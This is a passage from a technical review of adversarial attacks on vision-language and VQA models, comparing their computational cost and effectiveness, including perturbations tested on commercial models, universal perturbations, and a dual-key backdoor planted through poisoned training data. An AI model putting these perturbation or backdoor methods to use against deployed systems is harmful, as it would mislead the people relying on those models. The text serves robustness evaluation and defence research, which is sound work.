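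An evaluator has to run the attack on every example, including those where it fails. VQAttack alone would need 2.9 million gradient passes for the 7,000 examples and five source models that Yin and colleagues report, if every question had three informative words and three accepted answers. The three rival image attacks and Co-Attack, at forty passes each, would need another 5.6 million. Testing five victims instead of one adds only forward runs, because the attacker computes each perturbation once per source model and applies it to every victim. A white-box evaluation needs a separate search for each victim.

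Chen and colleagues describe how the computation required limited their tests. They measured ordinary performance on the full evaluation sets but attacked only 500 images from each dataset. For each image they ran up to five rounds of 100 updates, using a different reference answer in each round. They kept the lowest score and stopped early where they could. That is at most 500 gradient passes per image and 250,000 per dataset. Their APGD tests cover 24 combinations of model, dataset and image budget, which gives an upper limit of six million passes.

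A smaller sample also makes the results less certain. A success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points with 500 examples, compared with 1.4 points with 5,000. Running two attacks on the same examples makes smaller differences detectable, but a lead of two or three points on 500 examples is still weak evidence that one attack is better.

Cutting the number of steps biases the result. If the attack stops before it has found the errors within its budget, the model appears more robust than it is, and a larger sample won't correct this.

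Defences that change each image at random require even more computation for a fair test. The evaluator has to average the gradient over several random versions at every step so that the perturbation works against most of them. With twenty versions, five rounds of 100 updates require 10,000 gradient passes per image, or five million for 500 images. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on TextVQA with different numbers of versions. They generated new attacks for the smaller numbers of versions, but reused part of an earlier set for twenty.

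## 2025 and 2026: fewer or lighter steps for each example

Running fewer steps reduces the computation an attack needs, but it usually weakens the attack. Researchers have recently tried to avoid this tradeoff by skipping layers whose results have barely changed, by computing gradients through only part of the model, and by starting the search from a perturbation generated by a trained network. A fourth approach keeps the computation per step the same and adjusts the step's length, so that the same number of steps produces a stronger attack.

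### Reusing layers that have barely changed

PGD shifts each pixel value only slightly per step, so the network repeats much of the previous step's work. Hou and colleagues measured this while attacking ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. For each layer they recorded how far its input moved from one step to the next:

‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖

Here aₜ is the layer's input at step t. At the ninth layer they list, this change fell from 24.1% to 8.9% within three more steps, and at the seventeenth it fell from 46.7% to 12.0%.

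Their method, Spiking-PGD, treats the attack as a grid with a row for each step and a column for each layer. An entry δₜₗ of 1 means that the program computes layer l at step t, and a 0 means that it reuses the output stored at the step before. If cₜₗ is the cost of computing the layer, the total is

Σₜ Σₗ cₜₗ · δₜₗ

The ideal grid would give the highest final loss for a fixed total. Stopping early is one possible grid, with rows of ones followed by rows of zeros, so the ideal grid is at least as good. Twenty steps and eighteen layers allow 2³⁶⁰ grids, too many to search directly. Hou and colleagues therefore compute a layer only if its input has changed by at least a threshold ρ, and otherwise reuse the stored output.

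Take an invented network of three equally expensive layers and a threshold of 0.05:

| Step | Change at layer 1 | Change at layer 2 | Change at layer 3 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | none yet | none yet | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1, 0, 0 |

The program computes nine of the twelve layers, or 75%. At step 4 it reuses the output of layer 2, so layer 3 receives the same input as before and the program reuses its output too. That output still dates from step 2, because the rule compares only consecutive steps and can miss small changes that build up.

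This knock-on effect makes the threshold hard to set. The first layer's input is the image, which in the ResNet-18 measurements changed by 1.2% at first and by less later. If the published rule applies to that layer, any threshold above 1.2% freezes the entire forward run after the first step, and the search keeps using its first gradient. Hou and colleagues start from a threshold of 10% in one experiment, so their program may treat the first layer differently.

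Reuse also breaks the gradient, because a stored output has no computed connection to the layer's current input and standard software therefore returns a gradient of zero. To repair this, the program takes the gradient at the stored output and passes it back through the layer's weights, as if the layer had just run. The attack is much stronger with this repair, especially when computation is scarce, but the backward run still has to go through every layer, so reuse saves computation only in the forward run. If the two runs take the same amount of computation, the example above reduces the total for the whole attack by 12.5%, not 25%.

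With equal computation, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy further than PGD and two related attacks on three sets of small images. Its lead was largest when computation was most limited. Hou and colleagues measure computation as a share of full-precision operations and don't time the attack, so the saving on an actual graphics card could be smaller. Raising the threshold saves more computation but moderately weakens the attack. As they cut computation, the attack lost strength more slowly with a perturbation limit of 2/255 than with 8/255, because smaller perturbations change the layers less. Attacks on VQA commonly allow 8/255 or 16/255, so the method would probably save less there.

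### Computing gradients through the image encoder alone

An attacker can save more computation by leaving out the language model. When Zini and colleagues did this, an attack on Qwen2.5-VL that had run for more than twenty minutes without success took about 100 seconds. In the four models they attacked, the image encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. If computation is roughly proportional to parameters, each gradient pass needs about a fifth to a sixtieth as much.

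Their loss is the mean squared difference between two encoder outputs. The attacker increases the difference between the perturbed image and the original to disrupt the model's description, or reduces the difference between the perturbed image and another picture to obtain a particular description. Zini and colleagues ran fifty steps on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and had a language model judge whether the model's one-sentence description had changed in meaning or now matched the other picture.

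With a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255, disruption succeeded on 93.0% to 99.8% of images, depending on the model. Steering the description was much harder, succeeding on 41.15% of images for Granite-Vision, 26.4% for FastVLM, 9.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the rate on Qwen2.5-VL to 25.0%, but the rate on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed below 2%. The paper has no matching success rates for attacks through the full model, so it doesn't show how much weaker the shortcut makes the attack.

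An attack can change how a model describes an image without making its answers wrong. A model may mistake a dog in a meadow for a sheep and still correctly answer "green" when asked about the grass. *VEAttack* (2025) tests an encoder-only attack on VQA itself. The attacker lowers the cosine similarity between the patch vectors of the clean and perturbed images, much as VQAttack does in the image part of its feature loss, but without running the rest of the model. The attack needs no correct answer and no knowledge of the task. It reportedly reduces performance by 75.7% on VQA and 94.5% on image captioning.

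VQA and captioning use different scores, but a smaller reduction on VQA is to be expected. The question is untouched, and the model can still guess a common answer from it, whereas a caption depends almost entirely on the image. However, an encoder-only perturbation doesn't depend on the question, so an attacker can reuse it for every question about the same image. VQAv2 has about five questions per image, so reuse would cut the computation per question to about a fifth, in addition to the savings from lighter passes.

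### When the victim has a different encoder

The shortcut is most reliable when the victim model uses the same image encoder as the attacker. Zini and colleagues assume full access to that encoder and leave transfer between models to future work. Their assumption is often realistic because many large vision-language models reuse public encoders, but an attacker may not know which encoder a commercial service uses.

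*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) sets out two conditions for success in that case. The perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, even if that encoder uses a different patch size or was trained on different data. That change must then carry through the connecting module and the language model to alter the final text. If a perturbation noticeably disturbs the victim's encoder for 40% of images, and half of those disturbances alter the text, the attack succeeds on only 20% of images, even if it worked on nearly all of them on the source encoder.

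Unlike an attack through the whole source model, an encoder-only attack doesn't take the later parts of any model into account, so it may mostly disturb parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the question. The same paper reports that models differ in the visual evidence they rely on, while the regions that correspond to the words of a caption are a more stable target. Earlier encoder attacks don't disturb those regions enough. The paper's proposed attack therefore concentrates on them, which brings some text back into the search for an image perturbation.

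Even a full gradient can be too specific to the source model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) examines how closely the gradients of a CLIP source model align with those of the models it is meant to fool. If a gradient points along (3, 4) and only the first coordinate also affects the victim model's loss, most of each step is wasted. The attacker can't detect this on the source model, where both coordinates raise the loss. Attacking one small encoder may therefore not save computation when the victim is unknown, since the attacker may need several encoders to find directions they share.

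### Starting from a learned perturbation

PGD usually starts from random noise unrelated to the image. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) started it from the output of SPARK, a small network they had trained to produce perturbations directly. They studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a model to describe one picture as if it were another. The attacker has no access to that model and instead perturbs the first picture to bring its vectors in several public image encoders close to those of the second.

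SPARK was tested as a way to speed up three attacks. The strongest of them, PRAFAttack, takes 300 steps. With three encoders, each step needs three gradient passes, so each image needs 900. SPARK takes the original image, the target's encoder vectors and the current perturbation, and returns a correction. It repeats this four times, starting from random noise and using the same 9.8 million parameters each time. A final function maps every value into the perturbation budget of 16/255, so no clipping is needed. SPARK needs gradients through the encoders only during training. After that, it processes a new image in a few forward passes, and the ordinary attack can continue from the result.

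The success rates below are averages over six open models, tested on new images from categories in SPARK's training data. Computation is in trillions of operations per image. The values for 50 steps and for 300 steps from SPARK are calculated from the published computation figures.

| Start | Gradient steps | Success rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 300 | 61.6% | 57.0 |
| SPARK | none | 53.4% | 0.37 |
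| SPARK | 50 | 63.4% | about 9.9 |
| SPARK | 300 | 69.0% | about 57.4 |

With 50 steps instead of 300, the attack did slightly better than before and used about a sixth of the computation. Without any gradient steps, it lost about eight points but used 1/150 of the computation. The better start also helps an attacker who keeps all 300 steps, but its lead over a random start had shrunk from 7.4 points to 3.4 by 600 steps.

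SPARK by itself depends heavily on images being similar to its training data. Its success rate fell to 40.8% on categories missing from that data and to 19.9% on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs. It held up much better as a starting point for the 300-step attack, adding 7.8 and 9.0 points to that attack's success rate in the same two tests. Apparently, even a perturbation that fails on its own can give the search a useful starting point.

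A version of PRAFAttack with five encoders also worked on current commercial models. On familiar categories, SPARK raised its success rate from 31.9% to 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.1% to 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 45.5% to 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon. An attack counted as a success if a language model rated the similarity between the victim's description of the perturbed image and its description of the target at 0.5 or higher out of 1. That is a fairly low bar, but the results suggest that image perturbations still affect the newest models. They give little indication of how often these models would answer a specific question wrongly.

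### How many images repay the training

Training SPARK took 13.1 million trillion operations. Shahgir and colleagues processed about 8.2 million training samples, each with four rounds of SPARK and a forward and backward run through the encoders in every round. To work out when this pays off, they use the five-encoder attack, which costs 893.3 trillion operations for 300 steps. Starting from SPARK, it reaches a similar success rate in 100 steps, which cost 297.8 trillion. The number of images needed is

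13,100,000 / (893.3 − 297.8 − 0.37) ≈ 22,000

The sixfold reduction in steps applies to the attack with three encoders, which uses less computation than the one with five and so leaves less to save. Computation per image falls from 57.0 to about 9.9 trillion operations, a saving of 47.1 trillion, so the attack must run on about 278,000 images before it saves as much computation as the training used. A test on 6,000 VQA examples, the sample size that Yin and colleagues report, would recover 27% of the training computation with five encoders and about 2% with three.

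Shahgir and colleagues have published SPARK's parameters, so other researchers can use it without training it themselves. However, it works only for the kind of attack it was trained for. When they scaled or clipped its perturbations from 16/255 down to 8/255, success was at most 5.3%. A version trained for the smaller budget reached 22.1%, close to the 22.5% that PRAFAttack reached from a random start, and the two together reached 25.4%. Replacing the training loss with another attack's loss lowered SPARK's own success rate from 53.4% to 41.6%. An attack that only has to make a VQA answer wrong has no target picture, so it would probably need its own version of SPARK and a separate training run for every budget.

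Shahgir and colleagues also tried giving each of the four rounds its own network. This quadrupled the parameters and lowered the training loss, but success on the victim models dropped to 50.8%. They suggest that the larger version overfitted to the source encoders. If so, a learned start can fail in the same way as a long gradient search, by improving on the source models while getting worse on the victims.

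### Steps that get shorter

More steps can make a transfer attack less effective. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the iterative version of the fast gradient sign method on ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on a different image classifier. The success rate fell from 37.1% with two iterations to 15.5% with twenty.

They trace part of the problem to the sign function. The sign of a gradient g is g/|g|, so a sign step of size α multiplies the gradient by α/|g|. As the search approaches a peak in the loss, the gradient shrinks and this multiplier grows, so the search can overshoot.

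Their remedy is to let the multiplier fall but never rise. They apply it to MI-FGSM, a common attack that follows a running sum m of past gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone. For each pixel value the new rule is

dₜ = min(1 / |mₜ|, dₜ₋₁), step = α · dₜ · mₜ

with d starting at 1. Suppose α is 2 levels and the momentum at one pixel is 2, then 4, then 1. The multiplier d becomes 0.5, then 0.25, and stays at 0.25, because 1/1 would be an increase. The pixel moves by 2, 2 and 0.5 levels. The sign method would have moved it by 2 levels every time. In effect, a pixel takes a full step only while its momentum is at its highest so far, and shorter ones afterwards.

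Tao and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule, the loss of the average of the images visited approaches the highest loss within the budget at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. They assume that the loss is concave within the budget, meaning it has no separate local peaks. They argue that this assumption is mild because the budget is small, but nobody has shown that it holds for a large vision-language model.

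The rule needs the same gradient passes as before, plus a little arithmetic, so it strengthens the attack without reducing the computation. On the pair of classifiers above, ten iterations of MI-FGSM succeeded on 36.3% of images, and the decaying version succeeded on 41.3%. In principle, an attacker could use fewer steps and give up some of that gain, but the experiments don't establish how many steps one could drop.

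### Decaying steps on TextVQA

In a white-box test on TextVQA, Tao and colleagues attacked the image encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM. They used two kinds of prompt, one with only the question and one that also included the words a text-recognition program had found in the picture. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the attacks. "Best earlier attack" means whichever of the four older methods, including PGD, lowered accuracy most.

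| Model and prompt | Before | One gradient step | PGD | Best earlier attack | Decaying steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with recognised text | 58.5% | 53.7% | 37.5% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 41.3% | 26.1% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| PrismVLM, with recognised text | 61.9% | 49.7% | 31.4% | 31.1% | 27.0% |

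The improvement over the best earlier attack runs from nothing to 4.1 points. It is worthwhile on PrismVLM and negligible on LLaVA-1.5. (The paper calls the loss of accuracy in points an "attack success rate", so its figure of 34.1 for PrismVLM shouldn't be set beside the success rates of VLAttack or VQAttack. As a share of the original accuracy, the loss is about 60%.)

Some of the improvement may come from the larger starting step rather than from decay. In the main experiments, MI-FGSM divides the budget evenly among its steps, while the new method begins with an α two to four times as large. In an ablation on image classifiers, the new method's success rate rose with this factor and levelled off once the factor passed 2. A fairer comparison would also give MI-FGSM longer steps.

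The recognised text had a larger effect than the choice of step rule. On LLaVA-1.5, the decaying attack removed 56% of the original accuracy when the prompt contained only the question, but 39% when it also contained the text. If the text came from the clean image, as seems likely, it still supplied the right answer when the attacked image no longer did. An attacker who could also change the words in the prompt would presumably regain much of the lost effect, but the test left the prompt unchanged.

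### ETV-Attack

*ETV-Attack* (Xu, Zhou and Zhou, 2026), published in *Pattern Recognition*, claims efficiency for attacks on VQA specifically. Its full title describes the attacks as efficient, "text-driven" and "visual-variable", with a role for pre-trained language models. A search found neither the publisher's abstract nor the full text, so the claim is unconfirmed here. It is unclear from the title whether the attack needs fewer steps or less computation per step, and whether it changes the question or only uses it to guide the changes to the image.

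### What happens when the question changes too

Of the four approaches, only decaying steps have been tested in attacks that change both inputs. Tao and colleagues added their rule to three existing attacks on image-text retrieval, which alter both the caption and the picture. With ALBEF as the source and CLIP as the victim, the strongest of these, SA-AET, succeeded on 54.23% of caption searches with ordinary steps and 60.25% with decaying ones. In the opposite direction, the rate rose from 35.97% to 42.34%. The rule applies only to the image, since words don't move in steps, but it evidently still helps when the text changes too.

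The other tests did not change the text. Hou and colleagues attacked image classifiers and graph neural networks, neither of which takes a question. The encoder-only attacks and SPARK change only the image. The savings from these methods don't carry over directly to an attack on both the image and the question, as VQAttack's schedule illustrates.

Reusing layer outputs works because consecutive inputs are nearly identical, which is no longer true when a word in the question changes. VQAttack also switches between several masked sentences within each iteration. The stored outputs of ALBEF's separate image encoder would remain useful, but with ViLT the program would have to keep one set of outputs for each sentence and discard them all whenever the question changed.

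The encoder-only shortcut would save less than its timing suggests. In the earlier example of 84 gradient passes, only the twenty feature steps could run on the image encoder alone, because the sixty masked-answer passes and the four joint steps need the text. Even if the feature steps took no time, the total would fall by 24%. Dropping the masked-answer steps would save far more, but in most of Yin and colleagues' tests those steps made the attack stronger.

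A learned start creates a different problem, because the number of iterations also determines when VQAttack changes the question. A sixfold cut like SPARK's would leave three of the twenty iterations. For a question with three informative words, the interval between changes would then be ⌊3 / 4⌋ = 0, and the schedule would not work. Four iterations would give a usable interval, but VQAttack would then change the question at every iteration, which Yin and colleagues designed the schedule to avoid.

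## Perturbations computed once and reused

SPARK's learned starting points shorten the search for each image, but the attacker still has to compute a new perturbation every time. Some attackers prepare one change in advance and apply it to every input. Each attack then requires no gradient passes, only adding the change to the pixels or an extra word to the question.

### A patch and a word that act only together

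The first reusable pair of image and question perturbations for VQA triggered a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model during training. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) trained models that answer normally unless two triggers appear together. In their main example, the model answers "wallet" to any question about any image if the image has a small patch in the middle and the question starts with the word "consider".

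A backdoor requires poisoned training data, whereas VQAttack and similar attacks change only the inputs and exploit weaknesses that remain after training on clean data. Walmer and colleagues assume that the user gets the model from a malicious supplier who has altered 1% of the training examples.

If all the altered examples contained both triggers, the model would usually learn to react to just one of them, normally the word. The word is a clear signal, whereas the patch has to pass through an object detector that the supplier can't modify. Walmer and colleagues therefore divide the altered examples into three equal groups. The first group, about one training example in 300, has both triggers and the wrong answer "wallet". The second has only the patch and the third has only the word, and both keep their correct answers.

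The patch also needs preparation. With plain coloured squares, the word alone set off the backdoor on almost 30% of questions. Walmer and colleagues then used gradient descent to design patches that the detector would report as a particular object with a particular attribute. The best patch, which imitates purple flowers, had a success rate of 98.3% with both triggers, 1.1% with the word alone and under 0.3% with the patch alone. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed.

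The second trigger makes the backdoor harder to discover, because a user might begin a question with "consider" by chance but would hardly ever do so about a picture that contains the patch. It does not make the backdoor more effective. In a broader test, backdoors that needed only a word succeeded every time, while those that needed a word and an optimized patch succeeded 91.8% of the time on average.

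### Averaging the loss over many examples

A universal perturbation needs no access to training. The attacker looks for one change δ that raises the average loss over N examples:

maximize (1/N) · Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, qᵢ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

To compute the gradient of the average loss over several images, the attacker averages the gradients for each image. Suppose that for one pixel value the gradients on three images are 4, 1 and −2. The average is 1, so the attacker raises that value in all three images. A separate attack on the third image would have lowered it, so the shared perturbation is somewhat weaker there, but it helps on most of the images. In practice, the attacker averages over a small random batch, takes a step, clips the perturbation δ to the budget and draws the next batch. If the training examples are varied enough, the perturbation also works on new images.

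The compromise works better with a larger perturbation budget. In one test of a universal attack on caption retrieval with CLIP, success rose from 56.53% at a budget of 4/255 to 93.35% at 12/255. *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which reports this result, suggests that a smaller perturbation can't hold enough information to work on many different images.

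### Universal changes to image and text

Universal attacks on both inputs come in two kinds. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, train a generator, a network that turns a fixed piece of random noise into the perturbation. During training it also receives the vectors of the matching captions. Their method, C-PGC, reverses the contrastive training by which models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions. It lowers

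log(M / (M + U))

where M sums the similarity scores between the perturbed image and its own captions, and U does the same for unrelated captions. If M is 9 and U is 1, the value is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If the perturbation brings M down to 2 and U up to 6, it is log 0.25, or about −1.39. Another part of the loss pushes the perturbed image away from the clean one. A second generator of the same design produces a word, which replaces one important word in every sentence.

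Yang and colleagues' attack, DO-UAP, drops the generator and updates the perturbation directly with averaged gradients. It pushes image and text apart and pushes each away from its own clean version. The second push matters because CLIP-like models keep image and text vectors in separate regions. An image can move away from one caption but remain among similar images, where other captions of the same picture still match it. On CLIP, adding the second push raised the average success rate from 89.79% to 92.78%, and slightly varying the brightness of the training images raised it to 94.36%.

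The table gives success rates on Flickr30K with an image budget of 12/255 and one replaced word. The figures are averages over six models, and the time is for one A100 graphics card.

| Attack | Rounds through the training set | Time | Finding the caption | Finding the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC | 2 | 6.71 h | 83.74% | 85.66% |
| C-PGC | 40 | 134.19 h | 88.53% | 90.52% |
| DO-UAP | 2 | 5.83 h | 93.45% | 93.44% |

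Yang and colleagues write that C-PGC takes roughly a week and that DO-UAP is 23 times as fast. Nearly all of that speed-up comes from running two rounds instead of forty. With the same number of rounds, DO-UAP saves about 13% of the time, though its success rate is eight to ten percentage points higher. The forty-round times look like estimates, since they are exactly twenty times the two-round times for eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. On COCO, forty rounds of C-PGC did slightly better than DO-UAP.

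Neither paper reports VQA results for its attack. Fang, Kong and colleagues list retrieval, captioning, visual grounding and visual entailment as their tasks, and Yang and colleagues test the first three. On captioning, DO-UAP lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 82.4, so the captions still agreed fairly well with the human ones.

DO-UAP's text change would also cause problems in VQA. In the published examples, it puts the word "biennial" into every sentence, so a girl in a pink dress becomes a girl in a "biennial" dress. The same substitution turns "What colour is the cat?" into "What colour is the biennial?", which a person couldn't answer. VLAttack and VQAttack look for a near-synonym of each word, but no single replacement can be a near-synonym of every word. A universal word therefore breaks the rule that a person would still give the original answer, and a similarity threshold of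 0.95 would probably reject most of the resulting questions. A fixed prefix, such as the phrases Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote by hand, suits VQA much better because it leaves the original question intact.

### When reuse pays off

A universal perturbation costs T once, while separate attacks cost c for each example. Applying a finished perturbation costs almost nothing, so reuse starts to pay off after

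n = T / c

examples. DO-UAP goes through 30,000 training images twice. If each image took one gradient pass, the total would be 60,000 passes. VQAttack needs about 84 for a typical question, so DO-UAP would break even after some 714 questions.

The measured times give a much higher number. At 5.83 hours for 60,000 images, DO-UAP spends 0.35 seconds on each, about 17 times as long as one PGD step in Qian's timings. Much of the difference may be because each Flickr30K picture has five captions and the attack also has to update the text. If a pass of VQAttack takes the 21 milliseconds that Qian measured, one question takes about 1.8 seconds. DO-UAP then breaks even after about 11,900 questions, and forty rounds of C-PGC after about 274,000, which is more than the VQAv2 validation set contains. These figures combine timings from different models and graphics cards, so they could easily be off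 by a factor of two or three.

Smaller training sets reduce this number. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) describes universal patches and universal noise computed from only 1,000 images and their captions. If we arbitrarily assume ten rounds through such a set, the computation would need 10,000 passes, equivalent to 119 runs of VQAttack.

The formula assumes that both kinds of attack succeed equally often. That assumption hardly matters to an attacker who wants many wrong answers and doesn't care which. An evaluator still needs to search separately for each example, because the failure of a universal attack doesn't rule out another harmful perturbation within the budget. Universal perturbations can be useful even below the break-even point when time is short, because the attacker does all the computation before the input arrives. For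 example, an attacker could add a fixed pattern to every frame of a video feed that moves too fast for an eight-second search per image.

### One image, unknown questions

An attacker can also reuse a perturbation across questions about one image, which is the purpose of QAVA. A perturbation computed for one question may not affect the model's answers to others about the same image. When Zhang and colleagues, who developed QAVA, attacked InstructBLIP with a single known question and then asked fifty, the VQA score fell only from 78.00 to 57.07.

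QAVA draws ten questions at random from VQAv2, regardless of what the image shows. For each question, the attacker runs the clean and the perturbed image through the encoder and the Q-Former, InstructBLIP's connecting module. PGD then increases the squared difference between the two outputs, summed over the ten questions, without using the language model.

The score on the real questions, which the attacker never saw, fell almost as low as when PGD had all fifty of them.

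| Attack on InstructBLIP | Time | Memory | Score on the fifty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known question, full model | 208 s | 32.62 GB | 57.07 |
| Fifty known questions, full model | 7,788 s | 32.62 GB | 42.41 |
| Ten random questions, QAVA | 387 s | 6.30 GB | 44.85 |

Since 387 / 208 is about 1.9, QAVA breaks even by the second question about an image. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the language model, not from reusing the perturbation.

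With QAVA's loss, averaging over many questions adds little. A single random question lowered the score to 45.70 and 25 questions lowered it to 44.07, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The number of questions mattered more when Zhang and colleagues used the full model's loss, and the score fell from 62.81 with one random question to 54.53 with 25. Most of QAVA's advantage therefore seems to come from attacking the Q-Former. Drawing fresh questions at every step did help, lowering the score to 41.14.

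In a test on VizWiz with one question per image, the attacker gained little by knowing the question. Attacking each image with its own question lowered the score from 33.08 to 10.48, and QAVA, which attacks without knowing the question, lowered it to 10.69.

### One perturbation for any image and any question

Kim, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use one pattern for all images and all questions. Their attack, Doubly-UAP, needs only the image encoder. Inside each attention layer, every patch has a value vector, which holds the information that other patches can take from it. The attacker adjusts the pattern so that these vectors point away from their original directions.

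The attack's success depends heavily on which layers it targets. In a preliminary test on LLaVA-1.5, attacking the value vectors of all 24 layers changed the model's classification of 21.8% of images, while attacking only the middle third changed 93.6%. Pushing the encoder's final output away from the original works well on single images but poorly as a universal attack, lowering LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score only from 80.0 to 72.1.

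The full attack used layers 14 to 17 for LLaVA's encoder, 200,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255:

| Model | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.0 | 0.3 | 61.3 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA | 56.6 | 2.1 | 50.2 | 2.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.6 | 46.8 | 32.5 | 26.3 |

The two LLaVA models have the same encoder, and the same pattern worked on both. Kim and colleagues computed another pattern for InstructBLIP, which has a different encoder.

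Computing Doubly-UAP's perturbation takes three rounds through 200,000 images, or 600,000 passes through the encoder. Zini and colleagues' encoder-only attack takes fifty passes per image, so Doubly-UAP uses fewer passes in total when attacking more than about 12,000 images. The number of questions about each image doesn't affect this threshold, because neither attack depends on the question.

A score of 0.3 is lower than a model would get by ignoring the picture and guessing from the question. In the published examples, LLaVA-1.5 repeats a meaningless phrase, so the pattern has damaged its ability to produce language as well as its ability to interpret the image. This makes the model useless, but a user would notice at once, so the pattern doesn't help an attacker who wants a believable wrong answer, such as "sunflower" for a vase of roses.

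### Whether the question needs to change

On LLaVA-1.5, Doubly-UAP does so much damage through the image that changing the question as well could add almost nothing. In QAVA, an attacker who doesn't know the question does nearly as much damage as one who does, which supports a similar view. Changing the image is often enough for an attacker who has the victim model's image encoder and only wants to spoil the model's answers.

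InstructBLIP, by contrast, scored 44.85 and 46.8 after the two attacks, close to the 41.40% that Goyal and colleagues' question-only model reached on VQAv2. The models and samples differ, but the similarity suggests that many of InstructBLIP's remaining correct answers come from the wording of the question. The scores by question type fit this. Under QAVA, it still scored 73.83 on yes/no questions, compared with 22.11 on questions that don't ask for a yes, a no or a number. Changing a word in the question could therefore lower its score further, but neither paper tries this.

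Changing the question probably matters more when the attacker doesn't have the target model's encoder. Image perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed on four versions of InstructBLIP lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 78.32 only to between 63.86 and 68.76. Most answers were still correct, so changing the question as well could lower the score further.

### MMAS, a universal pair for large models

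Fang, Fang and Wang tested their attack, MMAS, on GPT-4o and two other commercial models. It is supposed to learn one image pattern and one text change that together make a model give a chosen reply, such as "I am sorry", to any image and prompt. This would be the closest thing to a universal dual perturbation for VQA, but the paper has too many problems for its results to be strong evidence.

The text change is a vector of length at most 0.5 added to the prompt's embedding. As in Qian's attack, the changed embedding generally doesn't match any question someone could type, and GPT-4o accepts questions only as text. The results on commercial models therefore presumably come from the image alone, or from a conversion into words that the method section doesn't mention.

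The search has a similar problem. The attacker estimates gradients by adding random noise to the perturbation and measuring how much the loss changes, then adjusts the perturbation to lower the loss. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives the chosen reply. Computing P requires the model's confidence scores, but the paper's threat model rules out access to them. Elsewhere the paper mentions the similarity between the model's reply and the chosen one, which an attacker could compute from text alone. If the experiments used that measure, the search optimized a different loss from the published one.

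Even the term meant to coordinate the image and text changes appears to do the opposite. The attack minimizes the size of the product of the image gradient and the text gradient, with the stated aim of aligning them. But the product is 1 when both gradients are (1, 0) and 0 when one is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), so minimizing it favours perpendicular gradients over aligned ones.

The attacks' scores differ by the same amounts in 36 cases, which would be very unlikely if each score had been measured separately. The scores give the similarity between the model's reply and "I am sorry" for classification, captioning and two kinds of VQA. On MS-COCO, MMAS beats the stronger of two earlier universal attacks by exactly 0.050 on all four tasks for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2. The same holds for three of the four models on each of the other two datasets. In all 36 cases, the weaker earlier attack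 also scores exactly 0.030 below the stronger one. Fang, Fang and Wang don't explain this.

The computation time is just as unclear. One table gives six minutes, while the description of the experiments gives an average of twelve hours for each model and dataset. VQAttack takes 1.8 seconds per question, so MMAS would match its total time after about 200 questions if the first figure is right and about 24,000 if the second is. The paper also gives the image perturbation budget as both 8/255 and 16/255.

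An ablation on LLaVA, with images generated by DALL-E 3, should show what the text change adds. On general VQA questions, the full attack scores 0.854, the attack without the text change scores 0.438, and LLaVA with no attack scores 0.472. The text change's apparently large contribution seems doubtful because, taken literally, these scores mean the image pattern alone made the model less likely to give the chosen reply, while an older image-only attack scored 0.774 in the same setting.

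## What defences have gained

A defender can train the model on perturbed inputs, or change each input before the model answers, without changing the model. Tang and colleagues took the first approach in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2020), the earliest paper to change both the image and the question. They mainly wanted higher accuracy on ordinary data, but the training also improved robustness.

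### Training on perturbed images and paraphrased questions

Their model, BUTD, won the 2017 VQA challenge. An object detector finds up to 100 regions in the picture and describes each with 2,048 numbers, and the model answers from these features. Tang and colleagues perturb the features instead of the pixels, so the perturbed features may not match any real picture. The feature values run from 0 to 83, and the perturbation budget is 0.3. For the text, they translate each question into French and Portuguese and back, and keep the paraphrase that a translation model rates closest in meaning. Four people checked 100 pairs of questions and paraphrases and judged 84% similar in meaning.

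Each training example then has an original question q and a paraphrase q′. The attack perturbs the image features v once for each wording, which gives v₁ and v₂. The training loss is

L(v, q) + w · [L(v₁, q) + L(v₂, q) + L(v₁, q′) + L(v₂, q′)]

With w = 50, the clean example carries 1/201 of the weight. Tang and colleagues use this loss for five of the 25 training epochs, from the tenth to the fifteenth. When they kept using it until the end of training, accuracy on clean data was about a percentage point lower.

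The method raised accuracy on the clean VQAv2 validation set from 63.32% to 65.16%, a gain of 1.84 points. Perturbed images alone raised it by 1.73 points, to 65.05%, and paraphrases alone by 1.37 points, to 64.69%, so the two gains overlap almost entirely. Random noise of the same size gave no gain.

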